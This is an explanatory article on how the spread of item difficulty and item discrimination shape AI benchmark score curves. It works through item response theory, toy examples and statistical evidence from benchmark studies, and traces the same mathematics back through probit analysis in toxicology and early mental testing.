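# How the spread of item difficulty shapes AI benchmark score curves

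## What are a benchmark's items, and what does its score curve show?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers give to AI models to compare them. A grader, usually a program, marks each answer right or wrong. The benchmark score is the share of items the model gets right, so a model that solves 7 out of 10 items scores 70%. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) define accuracy the same way, as the average over all items of a mark that is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one.

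As models improve, their scores on a benchmark tend to stay low at first, then climb quickly, then level off near the top. OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, followed this pattern in under three years. In a table by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the best score for any model released by March 2023 is 1%. The best score was still only 7% by April 2024, but it reached 47% by September and 73% by December. The gains then shrank, with the best score reaching 84% by April 2025 and 91% by August.

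Even if the models improved steadily, their scores could have risen sharply in late 2024 and then more slowly, because a benchmark mixes easy and hard items. Suppose each item goes from failed to solved at its own level of capability. The score is then the total number of items solved so far, and it rises fastest at the capability levels where the most items become solvable.

### Capability, difficulty and the item response curve

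Capability is a single number for how able a model is, known as ability in test theory, the branch of statistics developed for human exams. The number has no natural unit. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and placed every other model relative to those two. The scale has no maximum, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

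Summarizing a model's ability in one number is a simplification. Epoch AI's table has three models within 0.02 index points of one another, at about 138.6, but their scores on OTIS Mock AIME are 40% (one setting of Claude Opus 4.1), 64% (o3-mini) and 73% (Gemini 2.5 Flash). In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) accept this simplification to keep their statistical model workable. They also report that it fails for Claude models, which tend to beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fall short of them on an image-based one.

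Item difficulty sits on the same scale as capability. It is the capability at which a model has a 50% chance of solving the item, leaving guessing aside. A model of capability 5 facing an item of difficulty 5 is therefore as likely to fail as to succeed. The item response curve plots the chance of solving one item against capability, and its usual form is the logistic curve, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Writing θ for capability and b for item difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is

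p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where a is the item's discrimination, meaning the steepness of its curve. Take an item of difficulty 5 with discrimination 1. A model of capability 4 solves it 27% of the time, a model of capability 6 solves it 73% of the time, and a model of capability 7 gets to 88%. With discrimination 3 the same item is much more abrupt, and the chance goes from 5% at capability 4 to 95% at capability 6. If the discrimination is very large, the curve becomes a step, and the difficulty is then a threshold in the ordinary sense.

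The arithmetic is easier in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A chance of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1, 88% has 2 and 95% has 3. On this scale the logistic curve is a straight line with slope a. With discrimination 1, moving from 88% to 95% takes as much extra capability as moving from 50% to 73%, though the gain is 7 percentage points instead of 23. Michigan Tech's *Item Response Theory*, a teaching page, sets the log-odds equal to ability minus difficulty. Every item then has the same curve, shifted left or right according to its difficulty. This is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, also gives the version with a separate discrimination for each item.

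Ho and colleagues point out that random guessing on four-option multiple-choice items earns about 25%, which raises the bottom of a score curve (a guessing floor). They also note that faulty items, such as those with a wrong answer key, can keep the top below 100% (a faulty-item ceiling). From here on, scores run from 0 to 100% unless the text gives other bounds.

### A ten-item toy test

Consider a test of ten items with these difficulties:

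2.1, 3.4, 4.2, 4.6, 4.9, 5.1, 5.4, 5.8, 6.6, 7.9

A benchmark's difficulty distribution describes where its items fall on the capability scale, and its difficulty spread is the standard deviation of that distribution. Here the mean difficulty is 5 and the spread is about 1.5, with six of the ten items between 4.2 and 5.8.

Five models take the test, with capabilities 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Suppose first that thresholds are sharp, so a model solves every item whose difficulty is below its capability and fails the rest. The last column of the table instead shows each model's expected score when every item has a logistic curve with discrimination 1.

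| Model | Capability | Items solved (sharp thresholds) | Score (sharp thresholds) | Expected score (discrimination 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0% | 5% |
| B | 3 | 1 | 10% | 19% |
| C | 5 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| D | 7 | 9 | 90% | 81% |
| E | 9 | 10 | 100% | 95% |

Capability rises by two units at every step, but with sharp thresholds the score rises by 10 points, then 40, then 40, then 10. This S-shaped curve comes entirely from how the item difficulties are spread, since the score at any capability is the share of items with lower difficulties. Gradual item curves give a flatter S. Model B, for example, has a 71% chance on the easiest item, a 40% chance on the next and small chances on all the others, so its expected score is about 1.9 items.

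Changing the item difficulties changes the curve. Moving every item halfway towards 5 halves the difficulty spread, and the sharp-threshold scores become 0, 0, 50, 100 and 100%, so the whole rise happens between capability 3 and capability 7. If the items are instead spaced evenly, at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5, the scores are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%. The curve is then a straight ramp, and only the flat stretches beyond either end make it resemble an S.

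The ramp matters because real scores do not clearly rule it out. Ho and colleagues fitted their model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, once with a logistic curve for each benchmark and once with a ramp, a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%. The two fitted about equally well, with the logistic curve accounting for 86.4% of the variance in scores and the ramp for 86.8%. So the evidence that score curves are flat, then rise, then flatten again is much stronger than the evidence that they have the specific shape of a logistic curve.

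Whoever builds a benchmark chooses the difficulty of its items, knowingly or not. The LessWrong post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* warns that a 10-point gain early on may therefore represent a different amount of progress from a 10-point gain later. In the toy test, for example, the steps from A to B and from B to C are equal in capability but differ fourfold in score. Another LessWrong post, *A benchmark is a sensor*, describes the trade-off facing a designer who has 1,000 questions to write. If the questions all have roughly the same difficulty, the benchmark separates models very finely near that difficulty and hardly at all elsewhere. If the difficulties vary widely, the benchmark covers a long range of capability, but few questions test any one level, so the measurements are noisier.

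### Three horizontal axes

A benchmark curve can have capability, training compute or calendar date along the bottom. The same scores can take a different shape on each.

Capability is the natural axis for the theory and the hardest one to observe. Researchers have to estimate it from benchmark scores, usually with a method that assumes a logistic curve, so a logistic-looking curve on this axis is partly a product of the fitting. Stanford AIMS Lab argues that without a fitted model, accuracy gives at most the order of models in ability, and the distances between them mean nothing. Stretching one part of the axis and squeezing another would change the shape of the curve without changing the order of the models. Claims about shape therefore need a scale on which equal distances mean the same thing throughout.

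Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Budgets differ by many powers of ten, so charts usually plot the logarithm of compute. Truong and colleagues found that estimated ability rises roughly in a straight line with log compute. Where that holds, plotting a benchmark's scores against log compute instead of capability makes the curve wider or narrower but otherwise keeps its shape. If every tenfold increase in compute added two units of capability, models A to E would have used 10^21, 10^22, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and their scores would trace the same S-shaped curve as before.

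The line differs from one model family to another. Ho and colleagues estimated its slope for three generations of Meta's LLaMA models at between 0.12 and 0.20 capability units per unit of natural-log compute. Training methods also improve, so newer models need less compute to reach the same capability. The paper's central estimate is that the compute needed falls by a factor of about six each year, with a range of 1 to 50 across the three families. Pooling models from many families and years in one chart will therefore spread the curve out horizontally, even if each family follows a clean curve on its own.

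A score curve plotted against date also depends on the pace of progress. It makes sense only for the best score so far, because weak models keep appearing. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 92% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, while Falcon-7B, released the next month, scores 7%. The best-score curve has the same shape against date as against capability only while the leading models gain capability at a constant rate. Suppose capability in the toy test rises by one unit a year until it reaches 5 and by two units a year after that. With sharp thresholds, the score takes two years to rise from 10% to 50% but only one to rise from 50% to 90%, so the curve is lopsided against date even though it is symmetric against capability.

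Progress at the frontier seems to have sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues found a break in April, when the rate went from 0.35 to 0.69 capability units a year, but their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the change in the same month, from about 8 index points a year to about 15, though it uses the same kind of index and so isn't really an independent check. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced in a straight line at 14 points a year since September 2024. If a benchmark's whole rise fell within that period, its score curve should look much the same plotted against date as against capability. The curve for OTIS Mock AIME started in the slower period and was still at 7% in April 2024.

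### What would make this an explanation

A benchmark score is a count of solved items, so any score curve, S-shaped or not, can be described as a running total. The running-total account therefore explains little by itself. To explain the curve's shape, it has to make claims about the items that could turn out to be false.

One such claim is that items have thresholds, meaning that a single item should go from mostly failed to mostly solved over a range of capability that is narrow compared with the range over which the whole benchmark's score rises. If success rates on every item instead rose slowly across the full range, the benchmark curve would mostly have the same shape as the item curves, and the mix of difficulties would have little effect on it.

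Models also have to share those thresholds, at least roughly. Two models that both score 50% on the toy test should have solved more or less the same five items. If they solved different ones, an item's difficulty would not be a property of the item. Stanford AIMS Lab presents a grid of 50 language models by 100 items. When the models and items are sorted by their totals, correct answers gather towards one corner and thin out towards the opposite one, as they should if largely the same items are hard for all the models. I think this is only suggestive, because sorting by totals produces some gradient even in a random grid.

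The claim that difficulty spread predicts steepness is the hardest to establish, although steepness itself is easy to estimate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The two have the same overall difficulty on the index, but ARC-AGI has a benchmark slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has one of 0.08. The benchmark slope is the steepness parameter of a logistic curve fitted to a whole benchmark. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

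Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as a sign of how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty, with a shallower slope indicating a wider spread. That may well be right, but their data cannot confirm it because they used average scores. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, each model's score was one average over roughly 16,000 questions. Gradual items can also produce a shallow slope, as in the last column of the toy table, where the curve flattened although no item's difficulty changed. Distinguishing between these two explanations requires results for individual items.

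## Why does adding up many items give an S-shaped curve?

A wide mix of difficulties and gradual items can both flatten a benchmark curve, and a short derivation shows how much each contributes. For simplicity, we start with items that have sharp thresholds, then make them gradual. The horizontal axis is capability throughout.

### Sharp thresholds: the curve is the difficulty distribution

As in the toy test, a model's score S(t) at capability t is the share of items with difficulty below t. Statisticians call that share, as a function of t, the cumulative difficulty distribution, F:

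S(t) = F(t)

Plotting the score against capability simply draws F.

The curve's slope at capability t depends on f(t), the density of items at that difficulty. If capability rises from t to t + h, the model gains exactly the items whose difficulties lie between those two values, which for small h is about f(t) × h. In the ten-item toy test, the score rises 60 points between 4 and 6, where six items lie, and 20 points between 6 and 8, where two items lie.

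Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, start from nearly the same identity. They place a weight of 1/N at the difficulty of each item in an N-item benchmark and write a model's score as the weighted average of its success rates at those difficulties. They compare two given models, whose score gap can grow, shrink or reverse depending on which difficulties carry the weight. If the items stay fixed and capability varies instead, the same average gives the benchmark curve.

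### One hump, no hump, two humps

An S-shaped curve switches once, from bending upwards to bending downwards. The slope of the score curve is the density of items, so the curve bends upwards where the density rises and downwards where it falls. The score therefore follows an S when the density rises to a single peak and then falls. If the density is not symmetric around its peak, the curve is still an S, but a lopsided one.

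The table compares three difficulty distributions, all centred on 5, with sharp thresholds. The first is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a spread of 1.5. The second spreads items evenly from 0 to 10. The third splits items equally between two bell curves, centred on 3 and 7, each with a spread of 0.7.

| Capability | One hump | Even spread | Two humps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
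| 2 | 2% | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 9% | 30% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 46% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 75% | 60% | 54% |
| 7 | 91% | 70% | 75% |
| 8 | 98% | 80% | 96% |
| 9 | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The single hump of item difficulties gives an S-shaped curve, and the even spread gives a straight ramp. With two humps, the score rises quickly, almost stalls between capability 4 and 6, then rises quickly again. Someone watching that benchmark when models are at capability 5 could easily conclude that progress had stopped.

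Adding items drawn from the same distribution makes the score curve follow F more closely, whatever shape F has. A benchmark with a million evenly spread items would still produce a ramp, just a smoother one than a benchmark with ten, so a large number of items is not enough to produce an S. The central limit theorem, the result that sums of many independent random quantities tend towards a bell curve, does not explain the S either, because it describes the random error in a score rather than how the expected score changes with capability.

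The hump therefore needs its own explanation. An item's difficulty may depend on many small features, such as the number of steps, the obscurity of the facts and the length of the question, in which case the central limit theorem could apply to the difficulties. Alternatively, benchmark writers may aim for one level of difficulty and miss by varying amounts. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, note that many test-theory models assume a normal distribution for both ability and difficulty, but that assumption isn't evidence that the difficulties of real items are normally distributed.

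Sun and colleagues provide some evidence from 25 real benchmarks. For most of these, they ran 12 language models, with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, up to 32 times on each item. They then estimated item difficulties with a statistical model that gives all items equal discrimination. For benchmarks of longer tasks done with tools, they used existing results from 15 to 66 models. They rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1 and calculated how far the items would have to move, on average, to be evenly spread.

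That distance is only 0.036 for CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks about reproducing published computational research, so its difficulties are close to evenly spread. It is 0.164 for MATH-500, 0.178 for ScienceQA, and at least 0.10 for 10 of the 25 benchmarks. A bell curve cut off three standard deviations either side of its mean would have a distance of about 0.12. The biology, chemistry and physics parts of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, have distances between 0.114 and 0.125, which match a bell curve. However, many easy items with a long tail of hard ones could produce the same distance. The result is therefore evidence against an even spread on these benchmarks, but it doesn't show that each has a single hump.

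### Gradual items: the curve is a smoothed version

Real items have gradual response curves. The easiest way to include them is to imagine that an item's threshold shifts a little at each attempt. Let the threshold be b + e, where b is the item's difficulty and e is a random shift with a mean of 0 and a variance of π²/(3a²), where a is the item's discrimination. The shift has a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped and has the logistic curve as its cumulative curve. A model of capability θ succeeds when θ exceeds b + e, and the probability of that is exactly the logistic item response curve, so the shifting threshold describes the same item.

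Now pick an item at random and let the model attempt it once. The chance of success is the expected benchmark score, and it equals the chance that b + e is below θ. So the benchmark curve is again a cumulative distribution, this time of the sum of a random difficulty and a random shift. As an integral,

S(θ) = ∫ f(b) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))) db

which smooths the difficulty distribution with the item curve (mathematicians call the operation a convolution). If every item has a curve of the same shape, the shift doesn't depend on which item came up, and the variances of two independent quantities add:

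**total variance = spread² + π²/(3a²)**

We can check this on the toy test. Its item difficulties have a squared spread of about 2.36, and the item curves, with discrimination 1, add another 3.29, for a total variance of 5.65. A logistic curve with that variance predicts scores of 5, 18, 50, 82 and 95% for models A to E. Adding up the ten item curves gave 5, 19, 50, 81 and 95%.

Smoothing also affects each of the three shapes differently. A single hump remains a single hump, because a logistic item curve can widen a hump but never split it. An even spread keeps its straight middle but gets rounded corners. With items spread evenly from 0 to 10 and a discrimination of 2, a model of capability 0 scores 3.5% instead of 0, but a model of capability 2 scores 20.1%, almost the same as the 20% it would score without smoothing. Two humps can merge into one. If half the items share one difficulty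 and half share another, this happens when the difficulties are less than about 2.6/a apart, where a is the discrimination, or 1.3 units at discrimination 2. A smooth S therefore doesn't prove that the difficulties have one hump.

These results don't require the item curve to be logistic. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a more general model in which every item has the same rising curve, shifted by its difficulty, and researchers estimate the shape of that curve from the data. The variance formula still holds, with the variance of the common curve replacing π²/(3a²). If the item curves are cumulative normals and the difficulties are normally distributed, the benchmark curve is exactly a cumulative normal.

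The assumption of a common shape matters more. Truong and colleagues found some benchmarks whose items were nearly identical in difficulty and discrimination, but in another the discriminations had a standard deviation of 0.61 and the difficulties one of 0.55. When discrimination varies, the formula still holds with 1/a² replaced by its average over the items, which depends heavily on the items with the lowest discrimination. Suppose half the items have discrimination 1 and half have 3. The mean discrimination is 2, but the items contribute a variance of 1.83, more than twice the 0.82 they would contribute if all had discrimination 2. Using the mean discrimination in the formula would therefore make the benchmark's curve look steeper than it is.

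An item has negative discrimination if stronger models fail it more often than weaker ones do. Such items don't fit the running-total picture, because they lower the score as capability rises. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo expect a well-filtered benchmark to contain none.

Guessing makes an item's curve less steep. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo give its steepest slope as a(1 − c)/4, where a is the item's discrimination and c is the chance of guessing correctly. For an item of discrimination 2, that is 50 percentage points per unit of capability without guessing and 37.5 when guessing among four options. If all items have the same guessing floor, guessing compresses the benchmark curve vertically but doesn't change how much capability it takes to go from 10% to 90% of the way between floor and ceiling.

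### Three spreads, one discrimination

To turn the total variance into a benchmark slope, take the logistic curve with the same variance. Its slope is

benchmark slope = π / (√3 × total standard deviation) = a / √(1 + 3a² × spread²/π²)

and it rises from 10% to 90% over 4.39 divided by that slope, since 10% and 90% are 4.39 apart in log-odds. The table works this out for items of discrimination 2 whose difficulties follow a normal distribution. The last column comes from numerical integration of the smoothed curve itself, without the logistic shortcut.

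| Difficulty spread | Total variance | Benchmark slope | 10–90% width (formula) | 10–90% width (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.90 | 2.31 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.34 | 3.27 | 3.42 |

When the spread is 0, every item has the same difficulty, so the benchmark curve is the same as the item curve. It is still S-shaped and still takes 2.2 units to rise. No choice of difficulties can make a benchmark of these items rise faster, and a narrower curve requires items with higher discrimination.

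Near that minimum, difficulty spread has little effect. Raising it from zero to 0.3 lowers the slope by only 5%, because variances add and 0.3 squared is small next to 0.82, the variance from the items' softness. Spread and softness contribute equally when the spread is 0.91. Well above that, the width grows almost in proportion to the spread, and softness adds little.

The same arithmetic shows how far average scores can mislead about difficulty spread. A slope of 1.34 could come from items of discrimination 2 with a spread of 1, identical items of discrimination 1.34, or sharp thresholds with a spread of 1.35. Someone who assumed sharp thresholds would overestimate the spread by about a third in the first case and infer a spread where there was none in the second.

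### Not quite a logistic curve

Even if every item curve is exactly logistic, their average usually isn't. When difficulties are normally distributed, the average is an integral with no general closed formula. Statisticians have studied this integral, mostly for regression models, and their results show how well a logistic curve approximates it.

On a benchmark with discrimination 1 and a difficulty spread of 1, a model one unit above the average difficulty scores 69.7%, based on a value given in *Inferential applications of the moments of the logit-normal distribution* (Holmes, Arps and Reale, 2026). The variance formula gives 70.6% for the same score. On a single item of average difficulty, the model would have a 73.1% chance of answering correctly.

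Pirjol (2026), in *The logistic-normal integral and the moments of the logistic-normal distribution*, shows that the integral has exact values at regularly spaced points. For the widest example in the table, with discrimination 2 and spread 1, one such point is two units below the midpoint. The exact score there is half of exp(−2), or 6.8%, and the logistic shortcut gives 6.4%. At the next point, four units below the midpoint, the exact score is 0.23% and the shortcut gives 0.46%. Both absolute errors are small, but the second estimate is twice the exact score. Extrapolating a fitted logistic curve to or from very low scores is therefore risky, even when the items behave exactly as assumed.

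The error in the middle of the curve is largest when difficulty spread dominates, because the benchmark curve is then almost a cumulative normal. *An absolute measure of heterogeneity for lnOR in meta-analysis* (2026), a paper on combining results from many studies, reports in an appendix that a cumulative normal and the logistic curve with the same variance differ by at most 2.3 percentage points, about two-thirds of a standard deviation either side of the midpoint. In the spread-1 example, the gap reaches about 1.8 points. If the logistic curve's slope is chosen for the best fit instead of to match the variance, the gap stays below 1 point everywhere. The difference is negligible for most purposes, but the fitted slope depends on the method. For the spread-1 curve, matching the steepness at the midpoint gives a slope of 1.21, while matching the variance gives 1.34.

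### How many items it takes to see the shape

The smooth curves above describe expected scores on a very large benchmark. A real benchmark has a finite number of items, N, so with one attempt per item, every score is a multiple of 1/N. Each item counts for 2.3 percentage points on a benchmark with 43 items, about the size of CORE-Bench Hard, and 0.1 percentage points on one with 1,000.

Sampling error is a bigger problem than the steps. If the items are a random draw from a large pool and the model attempts each one once, a score near 50% has a standard error of √(0.25/N), which is 7.6 percentage points for 43 items and 1.6 for 1,000. The error comes partly from chance in the model's answers and partly from chance in which items the benchmark contains. For discrimination 2 and spread 1, the answers contribute 5.9 points at N = 43 and the choice of items contributes 4.8 (the squares of the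 two add up to the square of the total). Averaging many runs removes only the first part. If the items have sharp thresholds, repeated runs give identical answers and all of the error comes from the choice of items.

These figures assume independent items. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of questions about the same reading passage, which can share features that make a model succeed or fail on all of them together. A benchmark with such questions provides less information than one with the same number of independent items.

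The choice of items also leaves gaps in difficulty. On the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, Sun and colleagues found that the five widest gaps between neighbouring difficulties cover half of the whole difficulty range. Larger benchmarks can have wide gaps too. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, has one gap covering 16.5% of its range. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only within a stretch of difficulty no wider than the largest gap, the benchmark may not detect the improvement at all, however often the test is repeated. This worst case can't arise if all items follow the logistic model, because a gain in capability would then raise the chance of success on every item, including those on either side of the gap. The score would rise more slowly across the gap, but it would still rise.

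With sharp thresholds and randomly drawn items, the staircase of scores stays within about 20 points of the underlying smooth distribution everywhere in 95% of draws of 43 items. For 1,000 items, the margin is about 4 points. A straight ramp and a logistic curve with the same variance never differ by more than 8 points, so a benchmark of 43 items can't reliably distinguish a ramp from an S, though it can show that scores start low, rise and level off. With 1,000 items and accurate capability estimates, the ramp would be distinguishable, but a cumulative normal and a logistic curve would still be hard to tell apart.

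Even pooling many benchmarks gives only weak evidence about whether item difficulties form a hump or an even spread. When Ho and colleagues compared ramps with logistic curves, the two shapes fit almost equally well, but the typical error for either was about 10 points, which is more than the largest gap between the two curves.

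## How did toxicology and mental testing reach the same model?

Pharmacologists in the 1920s were in much the same position as a researcher who sees only average benchmark scores. They gave a poison to groups of animals at increasing doses and recorded the share of each group that died. The shares rose along an S-shaped curve, and they wanted to know what they could infer from it about individual animals. Psychologists who built intelligence tests were using nearly the same mathematics, and some of it passed directly between the two fields.

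### Each animal has its own lethal dose

Trevan (1927), in *The Error of Determination of Toxicity*, showed that no single dose of a poison is just enough to kill any animal of a species. The dose of cocaine that killed every mouse was nearly four times the dose that killed only an occasional one, and for dysentery toxin the ratio was about 20. Researchers at the time usually summed up a poison's strength as a "minimal lethal dose". Trevan proposed replacing this with the median lethal dose, or LD50, which is the dose that kills half of a large group.

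Trevan explained the slope of the curve by differences between animals. Each mouse has its own lethal dose, and an injection kills every mouse whose lethal dose is no larger than the amount injected. The share killed is therefore a running total, like the score on a benchmark with sharp thresholds. Trevan read the increases between doses off his smoothed curve for cocaine. Of every 100 mice, 15 had lethal doses between 0.3 and 0.4 mg (for a 20-gram mouse), 38 between 0.4 and 0.5, 25 between 0.5 and 0.6, and 11 between 0.6 and 0.7. A few needed up to 1 mg, so the distribution had a single hump with a long tail of resistant animals.

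Toxicologists came to call the individual lethal dose a tolerance. Finney's *Probit Analysis* (1952), the textbook that made the method standard, gives the share killed at a given dose as the integral of the tolerance distribution from zero to that dose. This is the identity S(t) = F(t), with dose in place of capability.

The distribution of tolerances is often lopsided on the ordinary dose scale, as it was for cocaine. In *The Calculation of the Dosage-Mortality Curve*, Bliss (1935) reported that taking the logarithm of the dose usually made the distribution close to normal. He thought that an animal's susceptibility was an average over many cells, which would tend to make it normally distributed, and that the logarithm reflected how tissue absorbs poison. Finney thought the logarithm needed no justification beyond making the analysis simpler, and he noted that a power of the concentration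 sometimes worked better for fungicides. The normal shape thus depends partly on the choice of scale.

### Fitting the probit line

If log tolerances are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share killed at log dose x is

P = Φ((x − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Running Φ backwards converts a share into a number of standard deviations above or below the mean. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 95% becomes 1.645. The British pharmacologist John Gaddum plotted these numbers in 1933 as "normal equivalent deviations". Bliss added 5 to avoid negative values and called the result a probit, short for "probability unit":

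probit = 5 + (x − μ)/σ

The probit plotted against log dose is a straight line that crosses 5 at the logarithm of the LD50. Its slope is 1/σ, because raising the log dose by one standard deviation, σ, raises the probit by 1. The line is therefore steeper when the animals differ less in tolerance. SAS's manual page *The PROBIT Procedure* gives the same relation for tolerance distributions in general, where σ is a scale parameter that isn't always the standard deviation.

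Points near 50% mortality are more reliable than points near 0 or 100%, because a small error in the share killed moves the probit much less there. Bliss calculated that an experimenter needs about three times as many animals at 95% mortality as at 50% to estimate the probit equally well, and nearly ten times as many at 99%. His procedure starts with a line drawn by eye. The mortality expected from that line determines each point's weight, and a weighted regression then produces the final line. A dose that kills every animal has no finite probit. For those points Bliss used a correction by the statistician R. A. Fisher, because leaving them out would have exaggerated the number of survivors.

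### Bliss's beetles

Bliss's worked example uses data from Strand, an earlier researcher who exposed flour beetles to carbon disulphide gas for five hours at eight concentrations. Strand ran two series, with 234 and 247 beetles, and later analysts usually combine them, according to the data page *fbeetle*. Of the 481 beetles, 291 died. Bliss printed percentages instead of numbers of deaths, and one of them, 32.9% of 28 beetles, isn't a whole number of beetles. It appears in the combined counts as nine deaths, or 32.1%.

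The last three columns of the table show the mortality predicted by three curves. Each was fitted to the combined counts by maximum likelihood, meaning that it is the curve of its type that makes the observed deaths most probable.

| Concentration (mg per litre) | Beetles | Killed | Share killed | Probit curve | Logit curve | Asymmetric curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.06 | 59 | 6 | 10% | 6% | 6% | 9% |
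| 52.99 | 60 | 13 | 22% | 18% | 16% | 19% |
| 56.91 | 62 | 18 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 34% |
| 60.84 | 56 | 28 | 50% | 60% | 61% | 54% |
| 64.76 | 63 | 52 | 83% | 79% | 80% | 76% |
| 68.69 | 59 | 53 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 92% |
| 72.61 | 62 | 61 | 98% | 96% | 96% | 99% |
| 76.54 | 60 | 60 | 100% | 99% | 98% | 100% |

Two of the points are enough for a rough estimate. The lowest concentration has a log (to base 10) of 1.691 and killed 10.2%, which corresponds to 1.27 standard deviations below the mean. The sixth concentration has a log of 1.837 and killed 89.8%, which corresponds to 1.27 above it. The line therefore rises 2.54 probits over 0.146 log units, a slope of about 17.4. Its midpoint is at 1.764, or 58 mg per litre, and the standard deviation of log tolerance is the reciprocal of the slope, 0.057.

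A fit to all eight points has a slope of 19.7 (standard error 1.5). The LD50 is then 59.0 mg per litre and the standard deviation is 0.051 log units, so it takes about 12% more gas to kill a beetle one standard deviation hardier than the median. Fitted mortality rises from 10% at 50.8 mg per litre to 90% at 68.5.

Bliss himself got a steeper line because he left out the two lowest concentrations, which had killed more beetles than the others would suggest. His main line had a slope of 25.5, which implies a standard deviation of 0.039, and it gave an LD50 of 60.1. He fitted a separate line, less than half as steep, to the low concentrations and didn't try to explain the change in slope.

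A lopsided curve can describe the bend without a second line. MultiBUGS's *Beetles*, an example from a statistics program's documentation, sets three candidates side by side: the probit, the logistic curve (usually called the logit model in this setting) and the complementary log-log curve,

P = 1 − exp(−exp(α + βx))

which leaves 0 slowly and approaches 100% quickly. This is the asymmetric curve in the table. Deviance measures how far a fitted curve is from reproducing the observed deaths exactly, with lower values meaning a better fit. It is 11.2 for the logit, 10.1 for the probit and only 3.4 for the asymmetric curve, although all three have two adjustable numbers. With eight doses, a deviance above 12.6 would reject a curve at the usual 5% level, so neither symmetric curve fails outright. However, OzDASL's *Beetle Mortality*, a data-library page, reports that the points bend significantly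 away from a straight line in log-odds.

The better fit implies a long tail of unusually sensitive beetles, on the opposite side from the tail in Trevan's mice. Taking logarithms can't explain much of this skew, because the highest concentration is only 1.56 times the lowest and the log scale is almost linear over that range. But eight data points aren't enough to distinguish a skewed tolerance distribution from a poison that acts differently at low concentrations, and Bliss took the second possibility seriously.

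These choices hardly affect the LD50, which is between 59.0 and 60.1 for all three curves and Bliss's own line. They affect the spread much more, with estimates of 0.039 from Bliss's upper line, 0.051 from the probit, 0.053 from the logit and 0.058 from the asymmetric curve. The largest estimate is about one and a half times the smallest.

Pooling batches with different average hardiness also widens the overall spread and makes the curve shallower, even if every batch has the same spread. Another researcher, Shepard, used the same species and poison and apparently the same technique, but found a wider spread with a similar LD50. Bliss suggested that the average hardiness of Shepard's beetles might have drifted by 10 to 15% during data collection.

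### From the normal curve to the logistic

In *The Origins of Logistic Regression*, Cramer (2002) traces the logistic function to the early 19th century, well before anyone applied it to poisons. According to the training company Statistical Horizons, the American physician and statistician Joseph Berkson introduced the logit model for data of this kind in 1944 and argued that it was better than the probit. In *Approximation of Chi-Square by Probits and by Logits*, Berkson (1946) observed that the same mortality curve could be interpreted as either a cumulative normal or a logistic. The two models' predictions for the beetles, for example, differ by at most about 2 percentage points.

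The logit has a simple form on the dose scale. For the beetles, the odds of death are

odds = (dose / 59.1)^14.9

so raising the concentration by 10% multiplies the odds by about four. The straight line in log dose comes from a ratio of dose to median lethal dose, and Georg Rasch later built his model of mental tests on a ratio of the same kind.

### The same curve in test theory

Psychologists had fitted cumulative normal curves to yes-or-no responses long before the probit had a name. In the 19th century, experimenters asked people which of two weights felt heavier and estimated a sensory threshold from the share of correct answers. Finney notes that psychologists say "threshold" or "limen" where toxicologists say "tolerance". Bliss took the principle behind his statistical weights from an analysis of a sensory discrimination experiment. Finney thanked G. H. Thomson, a psychologist who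 worked on intelligence testing, for helping to trace the probit's history.

In 1925 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone extended the method from sensations to test questions, using the results of intelligence-test questions given to children in London. The share of children who answered a question correctly rose with age, much as mortality rises with dose. Thurstone assumed that ability was normally distributed within each age group and used the shares to place questions and children on one scale. In a 1944 paper in *Psychometrika*, Finney applied probit analysis, a method from toxicology, to mental-test results.

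Frederic Lord turned the idea into a general theory in *A Theory of Test Scores* (1952). He gave each item its own cumulative normal curve, known as a normal ogive:

p = Φ(a(θ − b))

This is the earlier item response curve with Φ in place of the logistic function. It is also a probit line with slope a, but here a single item has an S-shaped curve. In the tolerance model, the S-shape appears only across the population, because each beetle's response is a step function of dose.

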